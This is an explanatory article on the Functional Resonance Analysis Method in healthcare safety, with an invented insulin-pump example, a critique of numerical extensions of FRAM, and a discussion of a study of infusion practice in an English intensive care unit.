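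The effect of variability also depends on how much slack a system has. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work Hollnagel draws on, called a system tightly coupled if it allows little delay and few substitutes, so that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others. Saurin and Patriarca's taxonomy of interactions for use with FRAM includes the degree of coupling, waiting time and how visible the interaction is.

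People also learn to adjust to one another's variation, and Hollnagel expects that in a stable workplace the adjustments in different functions come to match each other over time. For example, nurses who know that the laboratory is slow at noon may send their samples at eleven. A new tool could disrupt such arrangements, at least at first, because its designers may not know about the noon slowdown and the nurses do not yet know how the software handles a late result.

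Hollnagel suggests starting with functions that have many couplings when looking for places where variations might combine. His example is "check identity of patient", which has five couplings to upstream functions and three to downstream ones. This is only a first screening, since a function with two tight couplings may matter more than one with eight loose ones.

### An invented example: low blood sugar in intensive care

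The following case is invented, and its figures are too simple to guide real dosing. A patient in intensive care receives liquid feed through a tube, while an autonomous infusion pump gives insulin. The target blood sugar is 6 to 10 mmol/L, and anything below 4.0 counts as low. A nurse takes a blood sample at half past each hour and normally enters the result within ten minutes.

Every hour, on the hour, the pump's software uses the latest result in the record. If the result is above 10, the software raises the insulin by 2 units per hour. If it is between 6 and 10, the software sets the insulin to 2 units per hour, and if it is below 6, the software stops the insulin. In this patient, each unit of insulin per hour lowers the blood sugar by 1 mmol/L per hour, and the feed raises it by 2 mmol/L per hour. The two effects therefore cancel out at 2 units per hour.

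| Time | Event | Insulin from then on (units per hour) | Actual blood sugar (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | Nurse takes a sample, result 10.6, and enters it promptly | 2 | 10.6 |
| 13:00 | Software raises the insulin | 4 | 10.6 |
| 13:30 | Nurse takes a sample, result 9.6, but enters it only at 14:10 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 14:00 | Software finds only the 12:30 result and raises the insulin again | 6 | 8.6 |
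| 14:30 | A colleague pauses the feed for a scan; the nurse is helping another patient and misses the sample | 6 | 6.6 |
| 15:00 | Software uses the 13:30 result and lowers the insulin | 2 | 3.6 |
| 15:15 | Nurse returns and tests the blood | 2 | 3.1 |

None of these events would normally count as a failure. The nurse was getting the patient ready for the scan and entered a result half an hour late. The software followed its rule. The colleague paused the feed because the scan required it, and the nurse then went to a patient who needed help more urgently.

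Without any one of them, the blood sugar would have stayed above 4.0. If the nurse had entered the result on time, the software would have cut the insulin to 2 units per hour at 14:00, and the blood sugar would have been 7.1 at 15:15. If the feed had continued, the blood sugar would have levelled off at 4.6, which is below the target but not low. If the nurse had been at the bedside at 14:30, the nurse would have stopped the insulin together with the feed, as nurses on this imaginary ward do without a written rule, and the blood sugar would have stayed at 6.6. Timing also matters, because if the colleague had paused the feed an hour later, with everything else unchanged, the nurse would have been back in time to find a blood sugar of 4.6 and deal with it first.

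The insulin and the feed interact only inside the patient's body, so an analyst who models only what staff and machines do will have no function that receives both. Since anything can perform a function in FRAM, the analyst could add "regulate the blood sugar", performed by the body. This would make it easier to see that the feed affects the same outcome as the pump but has no coupling to the pump's software.

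### Functional resonance and causal chains

Hollnagel contrasts functional resonance with a causal chain, in which each event brings about the next. ICAO similarly contrasts it with fault trees and related methods, which engineers first used to explain technical failures and analysts later extended to people and organisations. FRAM does not try to lay out every cause and effect in sequence.

The insulin example only partly fits this contrast. It includes one short causal chain, in which the late entry led to the second increase in insulin. But the increase did not cause the colleague to pause the feed, and neither event caused the nurse to be called to another patient. An investigator who traced a single causal chain back from the low blood sugar would find the old result and might stop there.

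Hollnagel goes further and calls such outcomes "non-causal", which seems too strong. The blood sugar would not have become low if the nurse had entered the result on time, so in ordinary speech the late entry was one of the causes. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, another page on the method's website, more carefully describes resonance as "not attributable to a simple combination of causal links". An analyst could draw the example as a fault tree in which the outcome requires all the events. But a simple tree would not show that the events had to overlap in time, and an analyst looking for failures would have had no reason to include the software's correct calculation.

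As in physical resonance, such as the swaying of the Millennium Bridge, the size of the effect depends on the system as well as on the small contributions to it. In the insulin example, the effect also built up somewhat over time, because the software responded twice to the same high result.

The comparison with physical resonance does not extend to measurement. An engineer can calculate a bridge's natural frequencies and test it for resonance, whereas a FRAM analyst has to argue from the couplings that resonance is possible. When Hollnagel says that human functions vary with high frequency, he means that people's performance can change quickly. Functional resonance can arise from a single coincidence, without repetition.

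*A FRAM Glossary* also compares functional resonance with stochastic resonance, in which random noise makes a weak signal detectable and the effect can appear immediately. This is closer to the insulin example, where variations that would each have gone unnoticed crossed a threshold together. The glossary does not call functional resonance "stochastic" because the variations in people's work are not random.

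Suppose nurses enter results late in one hour out of ten, and staff pause a feed in one hour out of twenty. If these events were independent, they would coincide in one hour out of 200. But preparing for a scan makes both more likely, and if every pause came with a late entry, they would coincide in one hour out of twenty. An analyst who knows that scans affect both can look for the combination in advance.

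### Changing one coupling

Suppose the pump's designers add a rule that the software may raise the insulin dose only if the latest blood result is less than 60 minutes old, though it may still lower the dose on an older result. In the FRAM model, the blood result was previously only a resource for "adjust the insulin dose". With the new rule, a recent result is also a precondition for any increase.

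The staff do exactly what they did before. At 14:00 the only result in the record is 90 minutes old, so the pump stays at 4 units per hour. The blood sugar is 7.6 when the colleague pauses the feed, 5.6 at 15:00 and 5.1 when the nurse returns. That is below the target but not low, and the nurse has time to restart the feed.

But if the patient's blood sugar had really been rising, the rule would have caused the same late entry to delay a dose increase that the patient needed. And if the pump alerted the nurse each time it held the dose, late entries would lead to more interruptions, which could lead to more late entries. Hollnagel describes this kind of loop in the 2013 report. Besides affecting downstream functions directly, variability can worsen the working conditions that many functions share, for example by leaving people with less time or more goals to meet. He thought that tracing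 such effects by hand would be too complicated and that analysts would need software.

### Managing variability

The last step of a FRAM analysis is to decide what to do about the variability. Hollnagel's course slides, *FRAM* (2017), list indicators, barriers and design changes among the options. The 60-minute rule is a design change that also works as a barrier.

Staff can use indicators to track how much a function is varying. Hounsgaard (2013) suggests some for when a patient leaves hospital. The number of readmissions may show that patients are leaving too early, pressure ulcers may show that they are leaving too late, and length of stay is the indicator for timely discharge. Hospitals often collect these figures already, but they reflect many things besides the discharge date, and a readmission can be counted only after the patient has gone home. For the pump in the example, the hospital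 could record how old the blood result was each time the software changed the dose, and count how often insulin continued while the feed was off. Either figure could reveal a problem before any patient's blood sugar became low.

Damping can make an upstream output steadier or, at the coupling, make the downstream function less sensitive to variation in that output. The 60-minute rule works at the coupling. The hospital could also steady the output by sending results straight from the blood analyser to the record, which would remove most late entries.

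In the 2013 report, Hollnagel recommends eliminating a risk wherever possible and calls this "by far the most effective solution". Damping keeps the variability but under more controlled conditions. His preference for elimination makes sense when a risk brings no benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that good and bad outcomes come from the same variability. For example, a nurse who enters results by hand can also hold back one that looks wrong, such as a result from a sample contaminated with glucose. An automatic link would remove the delay but also this check, so the analyst should find out how often nurses use it before recommending the link.

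Some variation is worth strengthening, such as the nurses' habit in the example of stopping the insulin when the feed stops. The hospital could support this habit by displaying the state of the feed on the pump and making sure that whoever covers for the nurse knows about the scan.

A written rule that insulin must always stop with the feed would spread the habit but remove the judgement behind it. A patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, needs some even without food. The 60-minute rule also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the limit suits each kind of patient, and someone has to respond when the pump holds the dose. The analyst would add these tasks as new functions and ask how they vary.

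## Numerical and simulated versions of FRAM

A FRAM diagram shows which functions may affect one another, but not which of those couplings matter most. A model with 30 or 40 functions can have dozens of couplings, and a hospital may be able to change only a few of them. Engineers also want figures they can compare with the failure rates they calculate for equipment. Slater and Hill (2025) write in *An “Intelligent” FMV (FRAM Model Visualiser)* that engineers do not take FRAM seriously without numbers. Researchers have therefore added scores, simulations and probabilities to the method.

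### Scoring the couplings

In *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017) started from Hollnagel's simple description of an output by its timing and precision. They gave each category a score and added a fourth level of precision, "wrong", for an output so far from the expected one that the receiver has to improvise.

| What the experts rate | Possible values |
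|---|---|
| Timing of the upstream output | On time 1, too early 2, too late 3, not at all 4 |
| Precision of the upstream output | Precise 1, acceptable 2, imprecise 3, wrong 4 |
| Effect of the coupling on the downstream function (one rating for timing, one for precision) | Damping 0.5, no effect 1, amplifying 2 |
| Scenario factor, for working conditions | 1 or more |

The score of a coupling is the product of all five numbers:

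score = timing × precision × timing effect × precision effect × scenario factor

To get the scenario factor, the experts rate how much variability each working condition causes in the scenario (1, 2 or 4) and how strongly that condition affects the upstream function (0, 0.5 or 1). They multiply the two ratings for each condition and average the products. If the average is below 1, they set the factor to 1.

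An output that is usually on time will sometimes be late, so the experts give each score a probability. For an output they judge on time, the probabilities of scores 1 to 4 are 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a timing score and a precision score at random, calculates the product, and repeats this 1,000 times. Patriarca and colleagues call a coupling critical if its score is over 24 in more than 5 per cent of the runs. They chose 24 because it is the score of an output that is too late (3) and has only acceptable precision (2), with an amplifying effect (2) and a scenario factor of 2.

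They tried the method on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake. Three experts rated a model with 24 functions in six scenarios. One coupling runs from the radio communication between pilot and controller to the pilot's decision to start crossing. Its score exceeded the threshold in none of the runs in the mildest scenario, 27.5 per cent in each of the next four, and 77 per cent in the worst. Patriarca and colleagues concluded that air traffic services should monitor everyday radio communication, for example whether people use full call signs.

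The published results do not fully match the formula. For the coupling that carries hazard notices to the function of keeping the airport surface clear, the stated ratings allow a score of at most 14, even in the worst scenario, but the results show it exceeding 24 in 0.4 per cent of runs. The coupling would not be critical either way, because 0.4 per cent is far below the 5 per cent threshold, but a reader cannot reproduce the figure from the published ratings.

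### One coupling from the insulin example

In the insulin example, the function "enter the result" supplies the blood result that the pump's software uses to adjust the dose. Suppose experts judge that the nurse's entries are normally on time and precise, and use the probabilities from the aviation study. They rate the effect on timing as amplifying (2), because a late entry can make the software respond twice to the same old result, and the effect on precision as neutral (1). For a busy shift, they set the scenario factor at 2. The score is then four times the product of timing and precision, so it is at least 24 when that product is at least 6.

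Timing and precision have only 16 combinations, so the analyst can add up the probabilities by hand instead of running a simulation. The score reaches 24 in 6 per cent of cases, which makes the coupling critical. On a quiet shift, with a scenario factor of 1, the score reaches 24 in only 1 per cent of cases.

Small choices can reverse this conclusion. The probabilities borrowed from aviation include a 15 per cent chance that the output is too early, which makes little sense for a blood result. If the analyst counts those cases as on time, the figure falls to 4.5 per cent and the coupling is no longer critical. If the analyst instead keeps the original probabilities but counts only scores above 24, excluding 24 itself, the figure falls from 6 per cent to 3.25 per cent.

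The method also treats each coupling separately. Experts rate every function's output directly, and the simulation does not calculate how a late output from one function changes the next function's output. Patriarca and colleagues join neighbouring critical couplings into paths after the simulation. In the insulin example, the simulation would not test whether the pause in the feed coincided with a late result, even if the model included the patient's body as a function.

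### A semi-quantitative hospital study

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resource Expansion*, used a similar scoring system to study how hospitals cope with a sudden surge of patients. They interviewed 25 experts from three hospitals and two emergency organisations in China, identified 24 functions, and defined four ways of organising the response. The experts rated timing together with either precision or intensity. The researchers again ran the simulation 1,000 times for each coupling, but they used a threshold of 6, instead of the aviation study's 24, to decide whether a coupling was "effective". In their worked example, an early but acceptable output with an amplifying effect on timing scores 8, which is above their threshold but far below the aviation study's.

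Li and colleagues then ranked the functions by how central each was in the network of couplings. They also fed the functions' estimated performance into a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how uncertainty about some quantities affects others that depend on them. The resulting overall capacity, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.548 for hospitals that convert their own wards to 0.587 for those that receive a complete medical team from outside. The ability to keep services running had the greatest influence on overall capacity in all four arrangements. Degrading the most central functions by 50 per cent reduced overall capacity by 17 to 24 per cent.

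Part of that reduction arises because the researchers gave central functions more weight in the total. The order of the four arrangements stayed mostly the same when they changed the modelling assumptions. This makes the order less likely to depend on one assumption, but it does not show that hospitals with outside teams cope better in practice. The gap of 0.04 between the best and worst arrangements seems too small to guide a hospital's choice without evidence from real emergencies.

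### Following patients through a model

Salehi's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Optimizing Socio-technical Operations in Healthcare Using the FRAM* (2022), relies more on observed cases. It covers frail older patients going home from three Canadian hospitals. The FRAM model has 38 functions, from a patient's first referral to a possible readmission, and draws on interviews with staff, patients and caregivers.

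Salehi's program DynaFRAM replays what happened to individual patients in this model. The analyst loads the model and a table for each patient that lists the functions in the order they became active, along with each function's time, output and next function. The program then shows the patient's path and records it as a video. Of the six patients Salehi replayed, one passed through 25 functions and returned to hospital, while another passed through 18 and stayed at home. Salehi also identifies problems in the process as a whole, including waiting lists for geriatric units and the lack of a discharge planner.

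DynaFRAM makes it easier to compare patients, but it does not predict what will happen to the next one. The two paths lasted 73 and 48 time units, but these totals do not measure how long the patients' transitions took. In the table for the second patient, a wait of almost 12 days takes 12 units, while a nurse's assessment and a physiotherapist's assessment take one unit each. The only output that Salehi could compare numerically was how many caregivers accompanied each patient, which was one or two.

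In a later chapter, Salehi and co-workers used the same model for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and learns which ones earn the most points. The program simulates a patient moving from function to function until the patient is at home or back in hospital. After each move, it updates the move's estimated value using the points just received and the highest estimated value for the next move. They calculated the probability of each move mainly from the six patients. For example, four of the six went from admission to a geriatrician's review and two went to the emergency department, so the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33.

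The researchers chose the points themselves, according to how much they thought each step helped the patient. Going home with services earns up to 5 points and going home without them up to 1, so if the program favours services, that result reflects the researchers' own opinion. The totals can also be misleading. Before any discount for later rewards, a patient who stays at home with services after a follow-up visit can earn 10 points, whereas one who is readmitted because the visit reveals a physical problem can earn 13. Readmission may be the right decision for that patient, but the higher total does not mean a better outcome.

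Salehi concludes that the approach can identify the path the program takes and score the system's performance along it. This shows that the technique runs on a FRAM model, but researchers would have to compare the paths it selects with outcomes for many more patients to show that it improves care.

Large models are also hard to read. Simone, Artime and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking “randomly”* that analysts often split such a model into parts to understand it, even though they chose FRAM to study the whole. The paper instead treats the active functions and couplings as a network, which an imaginary walker moves through at random. The walker can move only along couplings, and its movements depend on the variability that one function passes to another.

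The method calculates the probability of visiting each function and the mean passage time between functions, as Patriarca, Simone and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems*. Passage time is a distance within the model, not hours on a ward. They applied the method to a healthcare setting and report that it revealed strengths and weaknesses that were hard to see in the cluttered diagram. An analyst could use the results to decide where to look first, but a function that the walker rarely visits may still be vital. One example might be stopping an autonomous infusion pump by hand.

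### Probabilities inside the Visualiser

At first, researchers had to export a FRAM model to other software to calculate with it. *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2024) mentions links to Bayesian networks and to fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth instead of only true or false. It also describes a newer feature of the FRAM Model Visualiser that lets analysts attach their own data and formulas to each function and follow the values as the model runs.

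Slater and Hill used this feature to calculate the probability that a function succeeds. They multiplied the probability that the required aspects are present by the probability that the function itself works. For example, if a dose calculation needs three aspects, each present 95 per cent of the time, and the software works 98 per cent of the time, the function succeeds about 84 per cent of the time. The program has ready-made settings for human, organisational, technological and AI functions, so the analyst does not have to enter the formulas.

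The multiplication in this example is correct only if the three aspects go missing independently. A staff shortage could delay the blood sample, the data entry and the pump check together, and the calculation would not account for this. Slater and Hill demonstrated their method on a simplified chain of four safety barriers, which shows how the calculation works but not whether its results match real failure rates.

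### Language models as analysts

Building a FRAM model takes many hours of interviews and coding, and some researchers have asked whether a large language model could do part of the work. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) worked through healthcare and aviation examples with ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). They concluded that such tools could help analysts produce a first model. The study was exploratory, and a safety specialist guided the conversation throughout.

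In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) set a harder test by having ChatGPT and Gemini carry out the analysis on their own. The test covered both FRAM and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the instructions more closely, but both tools produced weak analyses.

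*How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models*, an article on the FRAM website, describes how to use a language model to draft a FRAM model. The analyst gives the language model a written description of an activity and a template in the Visualiser's file format, and it returns a file that the Visualiser can open as a diagram. The article's examples are making a cup of tea and preparing a ferry for departure. A file that opens has the right format, but someone who knows the ferry still has to check that the functions in it are correct.

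Sujan and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is far behind the language models available in late 2026, so newer ones may well avoid some of the weaknesses that these studies found. But a better language model still depends on the description it receives. If a hospital supplies only its written procedures, the result will be a FRAM model of work-as-imagined. The analyst would still need to watch the work and talk to the staff. A language model could then help sort the notes or suggest couplings that the team had missed.

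### Whether the scores are measurements

Most of the numbers in these studies are based on opinion. The experts in the aviation study did not count late radio messages. *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2017), a railway study by some of the same researchers, also relied on expert judgement for its scores. Multiplying such ratings and sampling them 1,000 times adds no information about the work, but it makes them look like measurements, especially when a result has four decimal places. According to Slater and Hill, many human-factors specialists see no need for numbers because they use the diagram to understand the work.

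The usual reply is that the scores are meant to rank couplings, not to predict harm. Patriarca and colleagues say they aim to support a safety investigation and help choose what to monitor. Slater and Hill similarly suggest that numbers can be useful even if they are only relative ratings. On this view, a score of 24 gives the team a reason to look at that coupling first, but does not estimate how many patients will come to harm. This seems a reasonable, if limited, defence, because teams have to set priorities anyway and written ratings are easier for colleagues to challenge than an unexplained choice.

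However, the ranking also depends on the particular numbers. In the Monte Carlo version, an output that is too late but precise scores 3, and one that is too early and only acceptable scores 4. If the experts had given "too late" a 5 and "not at all" a 6, the categories would be in the same order, but the late output would rank higher. The method provides no basis for giving "too late" a 3 rather than a 5.

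The scores also fit poorly with FRAM's principle that variation can be useful. An output that is on time and precise gets the lowest score, and any departure raises it. Li and colleagues explicitly convert higher variability into poorer performance. A nurse who holds back a suspicious blood result to repeat the test would get a worse timing score, even if the delay prevented a wrong dose.

Hospitals could replace some of the judgements with data. For the insulin pump, time stamps in the electronic record would show how often nurses enter results late, so the experts would need to judge only how much a late entry matters. Patriarca and colleagues suggest that real data could help to validate their method. Where no records exist, the analyst can at least vary the ratings within plausible limits and see which couplings still rank near the top.

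## What FRAM found about infusions in intensive care

In their infusion study, Furniss and colleagues modelled how one English intensive care unit gave drugs by infusion. They described where the work varied and asked what conflicts staff were dealing with when it did, without using scores or simulations. The unit's staff wanted to know how automated and autonomous technology could help with infusions, but they had no autonomous pump yet, so the model shows the work that such a pump would become part of.

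### The unit and the team

The unit has 20 beds and belongs to a teaching hospital in the Midlands. It generally has one nurse per patient, and doctors are usually close by. At the time of the study, doctors wrote prescriptions on paper charts, and two nurses signed on paper to record a double check. Nurses entered the volumes given into an electronic record. The pumps had a drug library with soft limits, which nurses could override, and hard limits, which they could not.

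The unit had also paid to simplify some of the work. Drugs including insulin and adrenaline arrived ready to give to the patient. Others, such as morphine, only had to be drawn up into a syringe. Nurses prepared the remaining drugs on the ward.

Three of the paper's seven authors worked for the hospital trust. The other four were two human-factors specialists, a computer scientist from the University of York and a member of NHS Digital, a national health IT body. The clinicians, whose backgrounds were in intensive care nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia, explained the work to the others at monthly workshops in 2018 and 2019 and during walkthroughs of the process. Dominic Furniss and Mark Sujan, who both had experience with FRAM, guided the analysis.

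The authors were also the only participants, so the evidence is mostly what a few experienced people told one another about ordinary practice, plus what Furniss had learned in an earlier project on infusion errors in England. The paper gives no figures for how often any of the variations occurred, so its descriptions of areas as highly variable are the team's judgement.

### Thirty-eight functions

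The model has 38 functions in seven areas.

| Area | Functions | Variability, in the team's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the medication | 4 | High |
| Preparing the infusion | 9 | Lower, because many drugs arrive ready-made |
| Interacting with patients and visitors | 4 | Lower, because many patients are under sedation |
| Administering the infusion | 13 | High |
| Double checking | 1 | High |
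| Monitoring and documentation | 3 | Some, for example when a ward round is rushed |
| Other work of the nurse, the doctor and the patient | 3 | Not rated, but it affects many other functions |

The counts for each area add up to 37, one fewer than the stated total of 38. Sujan's 2021 chapter on the same project gives 35 functions in six clusters. The three functions in the last row of the table probably explain most of the difference. Furniss and colleagues count them but leave them out of the diagram because the functions' influence is too unspecific to draw as couplings. Excluding them reduces 38 functions in seven areas to 35 in six.

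An area can have many functions and still vary little. Preparation has nine functions, but the pharmacy fills the high-risk syringes and bags the same way each time, so the nurse mainly has to pick the right one. Double checking is a single function, but it is coupled to many others, and the team needed a table to describe how it varies.

The low rating for preparation depends on this hospital's choice to buy ready-made drugs. Kaya, Ovali and Ozturk paid much more attention to preparation in their 2019 model of drug administration in a Turkish neonatal unit, and Furniss and colleagues attribute the difference to the ready-made drugs in their own unit. The pattern is likely to differ in a hospital where nurses mix most infusions at the bedside.

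### Orders that come late or incomplete

Most of the variation in medication orders comes from the conflict between starting treatment quickly and having a full written order. In an emergency, or when a doctor is busy, the doctor may tell a nurse to go ahead without a prescription. Sometimes the nurse acts before there is any order. For example, if a continuous infusion is about to run out and the doctor who should reorder it is unavailable, the nurse keeps it running and expects an order to follow. Stopping the infusion would comply with the rule but interrupt the patient's treatment.

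Written orders also vary, from a full dose and rate to just "fluids". If the missing details seem important, the nurse should challenge the doctor. Otherwise the nurse will probably go ahead with the infusion and fill in or correct the details later. The nurse is trading off efficiency against thoroughness, and the choice depends partly on where the doctor is. It is easy to ask a doctor at the next bed, but one who has left the ward may be hard to find and may resent the interruption. The nurse may therefore query a vague order at one moment and not at another, although the risk to the patient is the same.

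The nurse may also start the process by noticing that a patient needs a drug and suggesting it to the doctor. Furniss and colleagues think this matters because it affects whether the two share an understanding of the patient. An order that does not fit the nurse's understanding should make the nurse uneasy and lead to a question. This safeguard works for both spoken and written orders, but only if the nurse knows the patient well enough to notice the mismatch.

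### One spoken order

The following case is illustrative, but each step follows the team's account of the unit. A doctor is inserting a central line (a tube into a large vein) in a newly admitted patient whose blood pressure is falling. The doctor asks the nurse to start noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, as soon as the line is in.

In a routine case, the doctor would have written the prescription first and the other steps would follow from it. Here the doctor's spoken order is the input that starts the work. Noradrenaline is a high-risk drug, so a second nurse should also hear the order. The first nurse fetches the ready-made infusion, programmes the pump, connects the line and starts the infusion. A colleague who double-checks the rate has no prescription to compare it with, and presumably has to rely on what the doctor said. The first nurse then records the infusion in the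 nursing notes, so there is some record of it.

Somebody must now make sure that the doctor writes the order, a function that the routine case does not need. Its input is an infusion running without a prescription, and its main resource is the nurse's attention. Its output is a reminder, which is an input to "write the prescription". That function is upstream of giving the drug in the routine case but downstream of it here.

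The reminder is often unnecessary, because the doctor does the paperwork after the procedure. But if the doctor is called to an emergency on another ward, the nurse has to remember the missing prescription while looking after a very sick patient, and find the doctor later. If the nurse forgets, the next safeguard is the shift handover, when staff review the patient's chart and infusions. Until then, a colleague who covers for the nurse will find noradrenaline running with no prescription to show what the doctor intended.

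The spoken order saves time at the start but creates work afterwards, which also varies. An analyst who modelled only the written policy would have no reason to include the reminder, because under the policy the prescription always comes first. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, cite the infusion study for this feature of FRAM and found similar cases in emergency surgery. When a consultant postpones a night operation until the morning because more staff will be there, someone has to keep reassessing whether the patient can wait.

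### Ten to twenty infusions at once

A critically ill patient may be on 10 to 20 infusions at once and may need two nurses to manage them. The patient has only a few access points through which infusions can enter the body. Some drugs are incompatible and cannot share a line, and others have to be given at set times, such as an antibiotic every six hours. The doctor's orders may therefore be impossible to carry out together even if each one is correct.

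Nurses deal with this by working out what the team calls a "pecking order". They generally give the most critical drugs first, but they may give a short infusion before a more important long one so that the short one does not wait for hours. The order changes with the patient's condition. For example, a sudden rise in blood sugar makes insulin more urgent. Nurses who are unsure can ask a doctor or a senior colleague.

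Nurses may also run a drug through faster than normal to free a line for the next drug, after considering how this will affect the patient. This shortens the wait for later drugs, but the first may not be delivered as well.

A nurse should check that the access point is in good condition before using it. If it shows early signs of infection and the drug is urgent, the nurse may use it anyway, because delay could do more harm. This may lead to an infection that needs treatment, possibly with further drugs that would compete for the same lines. Furniss and colleagues mention the infection but not this added demand on the lines.

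The team doubts that a fixed list of priorities would work, because always putting critical drugs first would rule out the sensible habit of fitting in a less critical drug beforehand when it takes little time. A list might still help new nurses as a starting point, if experienced colleagues could depart from it.

Other work can also disrupt the plan. When a patient goes for a CT scan, staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions, such as the drugs that keep the patient unconscious. Afterwards, the nurse presumably has to work out the order again, with less time left for the timed doses.

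### Double checking

Under the unit's rules, a second registered nurse should check each infusion once, after the first nurse has gathered the drugs and before the infusion starts. Considered on its own, this function ought to happen every time, but nurses are also supposed to stay with their own patient. In a unit with roughly one nurse per bed, the second nurse will often have to leave a patient to do the check.

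Nurses resolve the conflict by adjusting the check to the risk they see. They sometimes skip it, but more often, it seems, they do it together as a quick confirmation, because a fully independent check does not fit the way they work. They also vary what they check, which could include the rate, the volume, the patient's allergies, the insertion site and any incompatible drugs already running. A trainee giving a high-risk drug may have all of these checked, while an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one may get a brief look, mainly to satisfy the rule. If the drug is urgent and nobody is free, the check may happen after the infusion has started.

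Either nurse can prompt a more thorough check, which the team describes as "push" and "pull". A checker who notices that a colleague is new or under stress can push for a thorough check, and a nurse handling an unfamiliar drug can invite one. Colleagues' habits matter too, since a nurse who checks pedantically may cause friction with colleagues who do not.

This is a sensible way to ration a scarce resource, but it has a weakness that Furniss and colleagues do not discuss. A second check is most useful for mistakes the first nurse has not noticed. A nurse who believes the wrong syringe is the right one feels no unease, so has no reason to ask for a careful check. If the checker is equally confident, the mistake reaches the patient.

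The effects on other functions are both good and bad. Each check interrupts the second nurse's work, so a shorter one leaves more time for that nurse's patient. When two nurses check together, they can also talk about the patient and see how the other is coping, which they might not do if each checked alone. The signatures on the chart look the same whether the check was careful or cursory, so a manager who counted them would learn little about its quality. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, makes this point about double checks in general. The barriers it lists, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary, are similar to those in the English unit.

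The evidence is less clear on how much protection a patient loses when nurses skip the check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double checking to a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses. But it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether nurses had checked independently, so the result could mean that a second check adds little, or that many of the double checks were the quick, shared kind.

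### Describing variability without judging it

In Hollnagel's last step, the analyst damps unwanted variability and strengthens the useful kind. Furniss and colleagues deliberately took what they call a non-normative approach, describing each variation and the conflict behind it without classing the variation as wanted or unwanted. They borrow the idea of a contradiction from activity theory, a school of psychology that studies work in its social and historical setting. For example, two rules that a nurse cannot obey at once form a contradiction. The hospital may be unable to remove it, so its staff need some flexibility.

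Their main reason is that an analyst who judges a practice early may stop investigating it. An analyst who has already labelled a cursory double check as unwanted is unlikely to ask what the nurse did with the time saved. The right judgement may also depend on the case. Giving a drug before the prescription is written may save one patient but expose another to a misheard dose, so a single label would be wrong for one of them.

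Not classifying choices as violations may also make it easier for staff to describe them. The team notes that staff can be uncomfortable admitting to things like using an access point with early signs of infection.

The team also left out the failures that safety analysts usually list, such as omitting a step or doing the right thing to the wrong object. They accept that failures are important and are part of variability. But they distinguish four ways of using FRAM, focusing on failures, on systems that excel, on wanted and unwanted variability, or on contradictions. They worry that if one study combines these, one will dominate. They expected a list of failures to return the analysis to finding and fixing faults.

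Some variation, however, serves no goal. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5 is not making a trade-off. The published table on administration covers the order of the drugs, the speed of infusion and the state of the access point, but not programming the pump wrongly, although nurses in the unit set the rates by hand. Furniss's team did not present the study as a complete safety analysis, and a hospital can examine the same work separately for failures. But someone who read only this study might conclude, without grounds, that programming was one of the safer steps.

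The approach is also less neutral than its name suggests. One column of the tables records how each variation "demonstrates resilience", and its most common label is adaptation. Many of the entries could have stayed the same if the column had instead recorded how each variation demonstrates a shortage of staff. The team also states that a written order should always follow a spoken one, which is a norm, though surely a reasonable one.

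Other researchers do judge whether variations are good or bad. In the study of a veterinary hospital, McMillan listed good and bad consequences side by side. Skipping the dose calculator, for example, speeds up preparation in an emergency but leads to more calculation errors. He then aimed to reduce unnecessary variation and support the rest. In *Enhancing team process improvement*, van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) studied hospital teams that use FRAM to reflect on their own work, including whether variations are desirable. Listing both kinds of consequence seems to avoid most of the danger that worried Furniss's team, since the analyst still has to find out what a practice achieves. A hospital also has to judge a practice before it can decide whether to change it.

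The non-normative approach leads to rather general recommendations. Furniss and colleagues suggest helping staff to recognise trade-offs, set priorities and know when to ask for help. Nurses already learn these skills on the job but seldom spell them out, so the team proposes that they share their strategies, for instance by telling stories about difficult cases. Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, describe a later study that used the same approach in an English surgical emergency unit, with 31 interviews and two workshops. It led to suggestions such as creating more opportunities for informal discussion. They concede that such suggestions can be adapted to almost any ward but may be too generic to put into practice directly.

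### One unit, seen by its own staff

The infusion study covers a single unit, and its authors say that comparing it with others would have been interesting. They also acknowledge that a nurse was the clinician most closely involved in the analysis and that they could have consulted more people to gather information and validate the model. Giving a nurse the largest role makes sense because nurses do most of the work. But a junior doctor might have given different reasons for late prescriptions, and a nurse new to the unit might have found vague orders harder to challenge than an experienced nurse would expect.

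McMillan's survey gives some independent support. His respondents worked with animals, in a different hospital, but they also described spoken orders, partial double checks and quick judgements about which safeguards they had time for. They tended to prioritise speed in anaesthesia and emergencies, and thoroughness on the wards and in intensive care. McMillan cites the English study, so he may have been readier to notice the same things. Still, these conflicts seem unlikely to be limited to one unit in the Midlands.

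The details depend more on the hospital. A hospital with electronic prescribing would follow up a spoken order differently, and one with fewer nurses per patient would face a harder choice over double checks. Furniss and colleagues expect FRAM studies of similar work to differ for such reasons, and also because analysts pick out different things in a complex system.

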